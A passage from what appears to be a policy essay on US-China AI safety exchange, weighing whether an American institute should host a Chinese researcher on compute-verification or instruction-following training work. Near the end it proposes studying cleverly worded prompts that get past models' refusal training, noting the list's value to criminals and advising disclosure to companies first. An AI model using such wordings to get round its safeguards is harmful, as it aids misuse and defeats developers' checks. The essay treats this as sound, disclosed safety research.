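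This is convincing for training methods at the leading companies but much weaker for verification, because a method of checking compliance is no use to the United States unless China accepts it. Chinese officials have little reason to trust a tool that Americans designed alone and then posted online, as it might contain a backdoor. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar point and suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find their flaws. Publishing American work also does not tell Americans how Chinese laboratories test their models or whether their staff take the results seriously.

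Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, gave a more self-interested reason for contact. Chow reports that she told an audience in July that talks show the United States where China is going with AI and could reveal weaknesses to exploit. This counters the view that only China would gain, but it also gives Chinese officials who read her remarks a reason to send people who know very little.

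Another fear is that Beijing will use safety talks to win looser chip controls, which Roytburg describes as one of Xi's main requests. The events of November count against this, at least for now, because the United States tightened the controls three days before Shenzhen and the leaders still reached their understanding on military AI.

### A request to spend a year at an American institute

Suppose a researcher at a university in Shanghai asks to spend a year at a non-profit institute in California. The institute publishes its results and works with models that anyone can download. She has no military ties that would lead to a visa refusal. In one version of her application, she wants to study ways to verify how much computing power a company has used. In the other, she wants to work on training methods that make models follow instructions.

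| What the institute should ask | Verification | Training for obedience |
|---|---|---|
| What is already published? | Many proposals, but few working systems | The basic methods, though not the leading companies' best data and settings |
| Who leads? | Nobody by much; each country knows its own chips best | American companies, by some months |
| What else could the work do? | Help someone hide computing power or defeat a chip's security | Make almost any model more useful, including to an army |
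| What access comes in return? | Tests on Chinese chips, or a place for an American in Shanghai | A place in a Chinese laboratory that trains large models |
| Who at home would listen? | Officials, if Beijing wants an agreement it can check | Developers, because people prefer models that do as they ask |

The institute should probably accept the verification project. The field is young, so she would help develop it as much as learn from it, and she may know things about Chinese hardware that the Americans do not. The return access matters for the science as well as for fairness, because the project could fail without it. China is encouraging its companies to use chips from domestic suppliers such as Huawei, and a method that works only on Nvidia's chips could not check a data centre full of Huawei's.

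The answer changes if the work requires the design of an unreleased American chip or the security plan of a working data centre. Neither is public, and both could help someone break in. The institute could keep the project by using older chips, an open design or a simulated data centre. It should also be careful if the researcher wants to spend the year defeating the seals that stop people from tampering with a chip. This testing is necessary because an untested seal is not worth much, but the two sides should agree beforehand to tell each other about every flaw.

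The visiting researcher's audience in China affects the value of her visit more than its risk. Evgeny Velikhov could turn the seismologists' plan into monitoring stations because he knew Gorbachev. If she has a colleague who advises a Chinese ministry, a method that works might be included in an agreement. If Beijing has already ruled out inspections, the visit may still produce good research, but the institute should not expect it to change policy.

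The training project is a closer decision. Almost everything she would see at this institute is something she could eventually read. If the institute publishes a method six months after developing it, and her colleagues in Shanghai then need three months to get it working, her visit saves them at most nine months on that method. The saving is probably smaller, because Chinese laboratories also develop and publish their own training methods. She would also pick up habits that speed up other projects, and the time those save is harder to measure.

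Chinese developers would be eager to use what she learned, but that is weak evidence that safety would improve, because they could adopt the part that makes a model obey its customers and skip the part that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The case for hosting her is stronger if the institute teaches both parts together and she plans to return to a group that tests models before release.

If the institute partners with a leading American company and its staff begin using unpublished training data, the answer should be no, unless the institute can keep her completely away from that work. The nine-month calculation no longer applies, because the company may never publish and her colleagues might need years to find the method themselves. The restriction would hardly affect the verification project if she did not need the company's records for it.

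The institute could also suggest a different question, as American reviewers in 1982 usually did when a visit worried them. Models trained to refuse harmful requests still comply with some cleverly worded ones, and developers in both countries want to know why. She could spend the year measuring when this training fails on models that are already public, instead of making it work better on new ones. This project would carry its own risk, because a list of wordings that defeat a model's training is useful to criminals as well as developers. The institute would need to warn the affected companies in both countries and give them time to fix the problem before she published.
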